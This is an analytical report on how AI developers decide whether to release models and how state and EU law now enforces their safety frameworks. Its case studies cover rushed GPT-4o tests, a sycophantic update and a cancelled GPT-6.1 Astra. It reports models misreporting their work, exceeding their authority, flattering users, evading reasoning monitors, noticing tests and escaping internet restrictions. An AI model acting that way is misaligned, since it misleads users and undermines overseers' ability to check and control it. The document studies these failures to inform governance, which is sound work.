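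It's hard to say how much of this was due to the written rule. After the Hugging Face attack, the public, regulators and future investors were watching OpenAI, so another accident would have been unusually damaging. In the terms used earlier, H and F were both high. Without the attack, the same framework might have produced a shorter delay, or none. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought the effort looked genuine, but said how long it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify that a model is aligned (The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*).

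### Limits shared by all developers

If developers abandon their criteria because of the cost of falling behind, they should be more likely to keep to a limit that applies to all of them. In the invented case, a company that waits alone loses $300 million, much of it because customers switch to competitors. If its competitors had to wait too, those customers would have nowhere else to go, and the delay might cost $10 million a week, or $60 million in all.

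Each company would still be tempted to cheat. If one launched while the rest waited, it could take their customers and gain perhaps $50 million a week until they found out and launched too. If that took one week, it would gain $50 million, which is less than the $100 million of harm it expects to bear. If it took six weeks, it would gain $300 million. A shared limit on development needs inspectors far more than a shared limit on launches does, because companies can hide a skipped test or a secret training run but not a public launch.

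On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would move as confidence in safety grew. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the proposal, notes that the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but that OpenAI did not specify the exact threshold or how a developer would pass.

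Those omissions matter a great deal. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a precise measure of how well a model predicts text, to determine when a check is due. But knowing exactly when a check is due would help little if each company could then decide for itself that its safeguards were adequate. The Astra launch had the same weakness.

Perplexity may also be the wrong measure. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A developer could keep a model's score below the limit while making the model more capable through reinforcement learning. The objection is persuasive because OpenAI rated Astra as Critical for what it could do to browsers and operating systems, which a text-prediction score would capture only indirectly. Kaplan nevertheless published Anthropic's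 figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the measure.

The plan Dario Amodei set out in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* relies on law instead of agreement. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, though he opposes a general pause. This partly answers the complaint by Williams and Freund that Anthropic, having blamed a collective-action problem, should push harder for regulation.

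A fixed wait is easy to verify, but 90 days may be too short for a dangerous model and needlessly long for a safe one. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, argued in August that pacing should mean giving a company enough time to meet a safety bar, not imposing a set delay. Her version fits the purpose better, but it is again hard to decide when a company has met the bar. Amodei's plan at least gives that decision to somebody with no stake in the launch. Of the two proposals, only his would clearly create a binding gate, because a government that could block training would not need the company's consent.

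Neither is in force, though some of the inspection has begun. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and has signed agreements with four outside evaluators. One of them, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. In the inequality, this raises the chance of detection but adds no penalty beyond bad publicity. The published plans do not give the evaluators power to stop anything.

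Any shared limit would also have to cover developers who might overtake those that are waiting, including developers in other countries. Otherwise, once an outsider was about to catch up, every member of the agreement could argue, as Anthropic did in February 2026, that stopping alone would only let a less careful developer take the lead.

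## Launches held back and launches that went ahead over warnings

No shared limit binds developers yet, so each company decides for itself what to do when its staff doubt a model. Four of these decisions are public in enough detail to compare. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 after hurried safety tests, and in April 2025 it released an update to the same model even though some testers thought something was wrong. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Five months later OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release.

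| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o update | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Too little time for tests | Behaviour "slightly off" | Could exploit the software flaws it found | Misreported its work and exceeded its authority |
| Raised by | Safety staff | Expert testers | Anthropic | OpenAI's researchers |
| Decided by | OpenAI's leadership | OpenAI; nobody named | Probably the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | OpenAI; nobody named |
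| Written criterion | Risk levels in the beta framework | None for flattery | None known for cyberattacks | No published limit on deception |
| Cost of waiting | Publicity just before a Google event | Very little | Sales to everyone else | A few weeks without an upgrade |

### GPT-4o's week of tests

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week. The company's Preparedness Framework was five months old at the time of the tests. Some safety staff told the newspaper they had felt pressure to finish by a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had already set. One person complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for staff. A member of the Preparedness team said a week had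 been enough time to complete the tests, but that doing them so quickly was not the best approach.

The warning was easy to pass over because the staff were objecting to the schedule and nobody reported a dangerous result. The beta framework limited deployment according to a model's level of risk, and a model can meet a rule like that more easily when testing is rushed, because testers with less time find fewer problems. A week is enough for automated tests, but not for a laboratory study or for outside specialists to learn how to get the most out of a new model. OpenAI had spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, but that work also included red-teaming and building safeguards, so the two periods are not directly comparable.

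OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. With two more weeks of testing, OpenAI would have lost the chance to overshadow a competitor. That chance had some value, but losing it would hardly have damaged the business. Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership made the final decision. Leadership had also chosen the date, so a safety team that wanted more time had to ask the people whose schedule it would disrupt.

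### The update that flattered users

The second case is much better documented because OpenAI published a long account of its mistake. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, or inclined to please users at the expense of honesty. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour can raise safety concerns, including for users' mental health.

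The fault came from training. To produce an update, OpenAI's engineers have the model write answers, score them with several reward signals, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For this update they added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. OpenAI concluded that the new signal, together with other changes that had each looked useful alone, had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

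The update then went through OpenAI's usual review. It did well on automated tests of mathematics, coding and conversation, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. No test measured sycophancy, even though the company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it.

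OpenAI also had expert testers talk to the model before launch, as it does with each new model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI went with the good results from its other checks over these impressions and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The choice had some justification, since a company that cancelled every update because a few testers disliked its tone would release very little. But OpenAI gave the user trial more weight than it deserved. Users' approval had been part of both the model's training and its evaluation, so the trial was likely to reward the fault it needed to detect. The testers' impressions were vaguer, but the testers were not simply reporting whether they had enjoyed the answer.

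By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about a day. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* records two explanations from staff. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, blamed unintended effects of the system prompt that came with the update. Joanne Jang, the head of model behaviour, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback from users. Both may be right, but OpenAI withdrew the whole update, which suggests that a better prompt was not enough to fix the problem.

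OpenAI would have lost almost nothing by waiting, so C was tiny in the inequality from the previous section. The company considered the update too minor to announce in advance, and the existing version of GPT-4o worked well enough for the company to go back to it. OpenAI launched anyway because it thought H, the harm it expected to suffer, was tiny too. Commercial pressure explains little of this case. Nobody had a test that could quantify testers' unease, so OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers it did have.

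### What OpenAI promised to block

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as "blocking concerns" in its safety review. It said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and would block a launch based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions even if user trials looked good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its deployment process and planned to let volunteers try some models early.

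OpenAI's promise to act on testers' impressions is unusual. Most release criteria become more reliable as they become more measurable, but a developer can measure only the problems it has thought of, and in April 2025 OpenAI had not built a test for this one. But OpenAI did not say who would give the approval or how many doubtful testers it would take to stop a launch. If the executive who wants the launch also decides whether the testers' doubts are serious, the promise only adds those doubts to an advisory review, and the same executive still makes the decision.

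OpenAI also concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch, but here it applied that principle only to telling users about updates, not to deciding which updates need a full review. The principle would have been useful in the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, where the model's resemblance to its predecessor was a plausible reason to skip the safety board.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic partly held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, limiting access to selected companies, including Apple. The model was very good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic restricted access because the model could potentially exploit those flaws as well (MacRumors, 2026).

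A restricted release gives defenders, such as a phone manufacturer, a chance to repair the holes a model finds in their software before criminals can use the same model. But the benefit depends on how quickly the partners can work. MacRumors reported that by August, AI tools were finding so many bugs that Apple was struggling with the volume and had limited submissions to its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

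It is less clear whether any written rule required the restriction. Cyberattacks by users are not among the four dangers that Anthropic assesses in its Risk Reports, so the company seems to have decided on the restriction outside its main thresholds. Dario Amodei and the responsible scaling officer presumably had to approve it. Neither MacRumors nor Semafor says who made the decision or mentions any disagreement inside the company.

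A developer loses less by restricting access to a model than by withholding it. Anthropic gave up sales to everyone outside the programme, but it could still work with large companies, learn how the model behaved in real use and show that it had built a formidable model. In September, OpenAI similarly offered GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations so that they could repair weaknesses. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares the two launches and adds that Mythos's abilities had drawn regulatory scrutiny. The Pentagon reaffirmed its ban on Mythos on the day Astra came out.

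Safety reviewers mostly benefit from being able to recommend restricted access, a middle course between a full launch and none. A chief executive who would reject a recommendation not to launch may accept one to launch to fifty companies first, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can recommend this. The danger is that restricted access becomes a way to avoid refusing a launch. It works well against misuse, because the developer can choose customers who are unlikely to attack anyone, but it does much less against a model that misbehaves on its own, since a trustworthy customer can still lose control of it.

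### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, 25 days after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version. The company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which relayed reporting by the Wall Street Journal. The new model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without human help.

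GPT-6.1 behaved worse than GPT-6 in two ways. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal, in an interview that Zvi quotes, that it was more deceptive and was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. A user who asked such a model to tidy a company's files might find that it had copied some of them to an outside service and left this out of its summary.

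The regression was partly a side effect of reducing what OpenAI calls laziness, a model's tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. CBS News reported that GPT-6.1 was less lazy than earlier models, but a model that persists through obstacles will sometimes break rules that block its task. Jain described "a trade off" between reducing laziness and keeping a model within its authority.

OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns during internal testing. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, an Associated Press report by Beaumont, also attributes the warning to them. OpenAI has not said publicly who made the decision. If the company followed its usual procedure, the SAG advised and Sam Altman or a delegate decided, though the board's Safety and Security Committee could also have intervened. The guidelines for training runs that OpenAI published on the day of the cancellation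 list the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist among those who should give approval. They may also have had a say in the release, but the guidelines concern training.

OpenAI also did not publish the standard the model failed to meet, and its framework sets no maximum rate of deception. The closest written commitment is its May 2025 promise to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. The decision fits that promise well, though Jain does not mention it in the reported remarks.

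### How much the delay cost

OpenAI lost unusually little by giving up GPT-6.1. Its predecessor was less than a month old, and OpenAI had released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* adds that the company expected to release others soon. OpenAI also hoped to develop the same base model into later versions of GPT-6 through more reinforcement learning.

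The cancellation put OpenAI at a real but short-lived disadvantage. Its annual developer conference began the next day, and it had used earlier ones to show off new products. Its main competitor, Anthropic, was also doing well. Zvi thought the cancellation left Anthropic in a strong position with Claude Opus 5.5, and suggested that Anthropic now had room to hold back its own next large model in return.

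OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after it cancelled GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the new version beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI was by then raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so investors evidently had not taken the cancellation as a sign that the company was falling behind.

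This cancellation was separate from OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models, announced a week earlier after an AI agent got around its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 was not one of the paused models. The pause was the greater sacrifice, but it was not a decision about a release. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said the pause hurt its competitive position and complained that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

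Launching would have been riskier than usual. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July, and days before the cancellation the company disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to halt the development of ChatGPT, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. If customers had discovered that OpenAI's newest model hid its actions from them, and that OpenAI had known, the scandal could have hurt the company far more than a missed product announcement.

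### What the decision proves

GPT-6.1 is good evidence that an advisory system can stop a launch. OpenAI's researchers found an alignment problem, their warning reached someone with the authority to act, and the company held back a nearly finished flagship model. OpenAI had no published pass mark for alignment, so the reviewers did not need a numerical threshold to be heard. In April 2025, OpenAI had gone ahead with a launch despite testers' doubts because other results were good. It held back GPT-6.1 despite good results on persistence and writing, perhaps because the researchers had test scores to support their concern.

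The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 is poor evidence about what happens when a chief executive disagrees with the reviewers, because there is no sign that Altman wanted to launch the model and gave way. Zvi reports that Altman, on CNBC the next day, described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, and paraphrases him as saying that the model would not have been good for users. If that was his view, he agreed with the safety staff and had no reason to overrule them, so a binding gate and an advisory review would have produced the same result.

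Altman's description can be read as reassuring, since it is better for a company to drop unsafe models routinely than to need a crisis to do it. It also fits his remark in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), published the day GPT-6 Astra launched, that he expected progress on alignment and safety to set the company's pace from then on. In November, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 as an example of holding a model back when it needs more time to meet the company's safety standards.

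But "not good for users" is a commercial reason as well as a safety reason. A business that pays for an AI agent does not want it to exceed its instructions or misreport its work, so this kind of misalignment makes the product worse. Other dangers do not make the product worse for customers. A model that could help a terrorist make a pathogen, for example, might satisfy every paying customer, and most of the harm would fall on people who had never used it. In September 2026, OpenAI's safety and commercial interests favored the same decision, so the case is weak evidence of what the company would do if they conflicted.

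Three academics quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* approved of the decision but were unwilling to rely on OpenAI to repeat it. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it great news, but asked for independent oversight of such decisions and a way to find out how OpenAI had made this one. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield considered it a small step and wanted governments to set enforceable rules. He was wary of companies' talk of slowing down, which he thought tends to accompany less actual change.

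Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that anyone was debating the matter, and compared GPT-6.1 to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison explains why a known fault should stop a launch. It works less well for recognising the fault, because engineers broadly agree on how to test brakes, while developers are still working out how to measure whether a model respects its limits. Baronchelli also warned that testing agents one at a time may not predict how they behave in groups, and said that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

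The release of GPT-6.2 raises a harder question about OpenAI's standard for releasing models. OpenAI reported in the system card, which Zvi quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was also better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

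Poor reporting to users was one of the two reasons OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1, and its successor, GPT-6.2, was released with a similar weakness. The weakness may be much milder, since leaving out an obstacle is less serious than lying about an action, and GPT-6.2 apparently did not repeat the broader decline in alignment. OpenAI also disclosed the problem, along with extra monitoring. But it never published a figure for either model, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 had missed or whether OpenAI changed the standard. Barez had cautioned in September that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared does not necessarily fix the problem. It is harder to rule out that the problem remains when a model notices tests more often.

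### Decisions that stay out of sight

These cases are not a fair sample. The public learned of the rushed tests in 2024 because employees talked to a newspaper, and of the testers' doubts in 2025 because the update was so obviously too flattering that OpenAI had to explain what went wrong. Launches that went ahead over a warning and caused no obvious trouble are therefore probably missing from the record.

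Unannounced delays are missing too. A developer that postpones a model by a month before announcing a date need not tell anyone. It may have good reasons to keep silent, since an announcement would reveal its plans to competitors and show customers that something went wrong. One delay that became public was Anthropic's six-week delay to the pretraining of new advanced models, which the company said had nothing to do with security incidents (InfoCom, citing TechCrunch). Reporter.gr calls the cancellation of GPT-6.1 a rare case of a large developer abandoning a release over safety, though all that is certain is that developers rarely announce such decisions.

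Companies also choose when to disclose cancellations. OpenAI announced this one a day before its executives met the president and while it was calling for the whole industry to slow down, so the news supported its public position. The safety concern may still be real, but the number of announced cancellations partly reflects how useful such an announcement is at the time. Three of the four cases come from OpenAI, which may be due more to leaks, publicity and the size of its audience than to how often it heeds or ignores its safety staff. xAI, Meta and Google DeepMind could have better or worse records without outsiders knowing.

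The absence of a catastrophe after a launch is also weak evidence that a warning was wrong, because most warnings are about small chances of serious harm. No catastrophe followed the release of GPT-4o in 2024, which can make the staff who wanted more time look overcautious. But suppose safety staff correctly estimate that each launch of a certain kind carries a 5% chance of disaster. The chance that ten such launches all pass without one is 0.95^10, or about 60%, and management would then see ten correct warnings as false alarms.

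One harmless launch is only weak evidence that the staff are wrong. A director who at first thinks it equally likely that the staff are right about a 5% risk or that the launches carry no risk should, after one harmless launch, put the probability that the staff are right at about 49%. After ten, it should still be 37%. Three or four uneventful launches therefore don't give a chief executive good reason to stop listening to the staff.

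Bad outcomes can also mislead. The testers looked prescient after OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update, but they had complained mostly about tone, and OpenAI had presumably shipped other updates that somebody disliked without any harm. OpenAI would have to count those updates too to know how good the testers' instincts are. Nobody will find out what GPT-6.1 would have done if millions of people had used it, so events can never show whether cancelling it was right.

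The four outside evaluators OpenAI signed up in November could fill some of these gaps. One, Apollo Research, will place a team of six in the company for four months and publish two reports on whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

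Under one of those terms, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This restriction matters particularly for the history of launch decisions. Test scores are recorded in files that an assessor can check, but a safety researcher's objection and an executive's reply may exist only in a conversation. OpenAI would then have to confirm that it had overruled its own staff before Apollo could report it.

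## When the law enforces a company's own release rules

Since January 2026, California's attorney general has been able to sue a large developer for breaking its own safety framework. New York's attorney general will have the same power from January 2027, and Illinois's from January 2028. If an OpenAI executive overruled a safety researcher in conversation, an attorney general suing the company could question both people under oath. Apollo Research would need OpenAI's cooperation to report what happened.

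### From a published promise to a legal duty

A company that breaks a voluntary policy mostly risks damage to its reputation. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed that September, adds legal consequences. It requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The duty to comply makes the company's own rules enforceable, so if its framework requires a safety test before launch and it launches without one, it has broken the law.

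The duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law's threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses the same threshold but does not count serious injuries.

The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, internal governance and how the company reviews risks and safeguards when it decides whether to launch. But the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject. It could comply by writing that its chief executive decides after hearing the safety staff's advice, and then following that process.

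With each new frontier model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of the other steps it took under the framework. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that launched a model in breach of its framework would struggle to write an honest summary without revealing the breach.

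SB 53 lets companies amend their rules. They must publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but not necessarily before the change takes effect. A developer could apparently relax a rule, launch a model a week later and explain the change two weeks after that. Anthropic holds itself to a stricter standard and promises to publish each new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy by the day it takes effect.

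The law would also apply poorly to a case like the Bing test in India. Its duties apply to the company that trained the model, so Microsoft would not break its own framework by skipping a review of an OpenAI model. OpenAI could be responsible for giving Microsoft the model, but the law does not treat sharing a model with another company mainly for evaluation as deployment.

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue a company for violating its framework, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Legislators cut that maximum from $10 million in late amendments, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. The law does not provide for a court order to stop or reverse a launch that violates a framework.

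### New York, Illinois and the European Union

The New York State Legislature copied most of this in its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which requires developers to describe their practices "in detail". The legislature's *Section 1427* (2026) sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Private citizens cannot sue under the act.

New York also bars a large developer from deploying a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists names, addresses and owners but no test results, so the requirement does not make release depend on how a model performed in testing. The fine for operating without a current statement is $1,000 a day, plus any fees owed.

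The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has much the same framework duty and the same maximum penalties as New York's law.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. A signatory must set criteria for acceptable systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, and go ahead with a model only if it decides that the model meets them. The company's rules must therefore allow it to refuse to go ahead, which no state law requires. However, the company writes the criteria and judges its own models against them.

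The European Commission enforces the AI Act and can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must follow its own framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has signed |
| Must hold back a model of unacceptable risk | Only if its framework requires it | Only if its framework requires it | Only if its framework requires it | Yes, by its own criteria |
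| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission, under the AI Act |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### Compliance documents and voluntary policies

OpenAI and Anthropic each keep their legal compliance documents separate from their main safety policies, so a promise may be enforceable in one document but not the other.

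OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California's SB 53. The state can therefore enforce the framework's promise not to deploy a model above acceptable risk without further safeguards. But Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework still lets the chief executive decide what risk to accept. If the state's attorney general sued over a dangerous launch, OpenAI could answer that the chief executive had found the risk acceptable. The attorney general would have a stronger case if OpenAI had skipped its tests or never recorded why it considered the risk acceptable.

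It is debatable whether the Preparedness Framework is itself enforceable. In May 2026 OpenAI said it includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements, which suggests the company regards at least part of it as voluntary. But SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the Preparedness Framework fits that description. OpenAI also wrote that the two documents "together describe" its practices. The attorney general could argue that OpenAI made Appendix B part of its legal framework by relying on it there.

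Anthropic has a similar split. It calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and says it deals with the specific requirements of laws such as SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks". The voluntary policy requires both the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer (RSO) to approve a Risk Report. California could enforce that requirement most easily if Anthropic's compliance framework repeated or adopted it.

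Companies have ordinary reasons to keep two documents. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework deals with much larger disasters than the law does, and Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain sense rather than as any statute defines it. But keeping two documents also lets a company put its more generous promises in the one that is harder to enforce.

The ban on misleading statements limits this advantage, because it covers anything a developer says about its management of catastrophic risk. If Anthropic announced that its RSO had approved a launch when the officer had refused, it could face a penalty even if the approval rule was voluntary.

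### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

The model was the first OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project said the Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, such as by deceiving people or hiding its abilities. It said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report it released with the model, because it considered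 the framework's wording "ambiguous".

OpenAI said that its tests and experts, including the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), had found no long-range autonomy. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for this ability and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not think the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before the release.

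The company alone used to settle disputes like this. Under SB 53, a judge could decide what OpenAI's rule meant, and the SAG's opinion would be only one piece of evidence. Good faith might not be a complete defence, because the statute's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not a failure to follow the framework.

California's Department of Justice would not confirm or deny an investigation, and there appears to be no public record of a penalty under SB 53 for a developer breaking its own framework. The state is adding staff who could bring such cases. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta is expanding his office's expertise in AI.

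### Lawsuits that do not depend on a framework

The closest thing to an enforcement action is California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, in which the state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. The state is asking for an injunction, but SB 53 does not provide for one when a developer violates its own framework, so the state must be relying at least partly on other law.

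Other states have also turned to older laws. In an August 2026 letter to Sam Altman, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), fifteen attorneys general said OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They did not accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework, and none of their states had a law like SB 53. They told the company to preserve any complaints or recommendations about extra safeguards for model testing. Those records could show whether managers had ignored advice. They also demanded that OpenAI not punish whistleblowers.

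Florida, one of the fifteen, had already sued OpenAI and Altman in June, when its Attorney General brought a case partly under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. Fortune (2026) reported the state's claim that OpenAI had ignored safety warnings from inside and outside the company. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the complaint alleges that Altman personally overruled safety staff to launch GPT-4o before Google's event. A private lawsuit, *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), makes the same allegation.

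These cases show that a company can be taken to court over an alleged override even without a framework law. The launch took place more than a year before SB 53 became law, and neither complaint proves that Altman overruled anyone. A person who says a product harmed them can sue for that harm, whereas only the attorney general can sue a company for violating its framework.

### What protects the people who object

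None of the three state laws gives an internal safety group or officer a veto, and none stops a chief executive from choosing or replacing the group's members. The closest thing to a legal veto is the power of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee to halt a release, which California's attorney general negotiated separately with the company.

California's SB 53 protects employees from retaliation if they are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. That should include most members of a group like the SAG. A company may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate.

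The law does not protect the act of refusing to approve a launch. But it might protect a memo in which a safety officer refuses approval and explains the danger to the chief executive, because the memo also reports the danger to a manager. If the company then dismissed the officer, the officer would have to show that the memo was probably a contributing factor. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the officer anyway. A court could also intervene before trial.

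This protection has large gaps. It would not cover the testers who thought GPT-4o's new personality seemed slightly off, because that was not a catastrophic risk. It does not protect disclosures to journalists, although the public learned of GPT-4o's rushed tests from a newspaper. It also excludes contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill, and outside directors and trustees, who are not employees.

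Illinois protects the same kinds of reports but leaves out California's rules on evidence and legal fees. The Illinois act sets no penalty for retaliation, so a dismissed employee would probably have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers.

### The Illinois audits

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide to the act by the law firm Morrison Foerster. From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has followed its framework. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings.

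The auditor can see unredacted documents and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit, though the company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. The report must describe material departures from the requirements and the reasons for them. It must also assess the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" who carry out the framework. An auditor could therefore report that a safety officer had a formal veto but no access to the test results. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

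An annual audit could expose an override that no employee was willing to report. But the audit would probably come months after the launch, and the auditor cannot stop a release. If the framework allows the chief executive to reject safety advice, an override complies with it, and the auditor might mention the override only when assessing how much power the safety staff have.

### Whether companies will promise less

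Enforcement should discourage quiet overrides even though the fines are small. Lawyers once had little reason to care about a safety policy, but now they have to treat a breach as a legal risk. An employee who sees a breach can report it to a public official with some protection. Records of an override could also come out in court and might harm the company more than the fine.

But the same law gives companies a reason to promise less. If a company promises that no model will launch without its safety officer's consent, the attorney general can sue when it breaks that promise. A competitor that promises only to consider the officer's views carries much less risk. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law's demands as a low floor: companies adopt a plan of their choice, change it when they need to, and avoid violating or lying about it.

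Some recent changes fit this worry. xAI removed its numerical limits six months after SB 53 took effect. In its compliance document, OpenAI calls its risk levels for manipulation and most loss-of-control risks "exploratory" and says it "may" seek outside experts' advice. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it gave other reasons, and it had less to fear from SB 53 if the promise was in a voluntary policy. None of this proves that the law caused the weaker wording. If a $1 million fine is too small to deter an override, it is also too small to explain much caution in drafting, so companies may be more worried about private lawsuits over broken promises.

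Legislators could make the opposite mistake by rewarding publication without requiring much of what is published. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would shield a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. As introduced, the bill would give companies a stronger reason to publish a protocol than to make it demanding.

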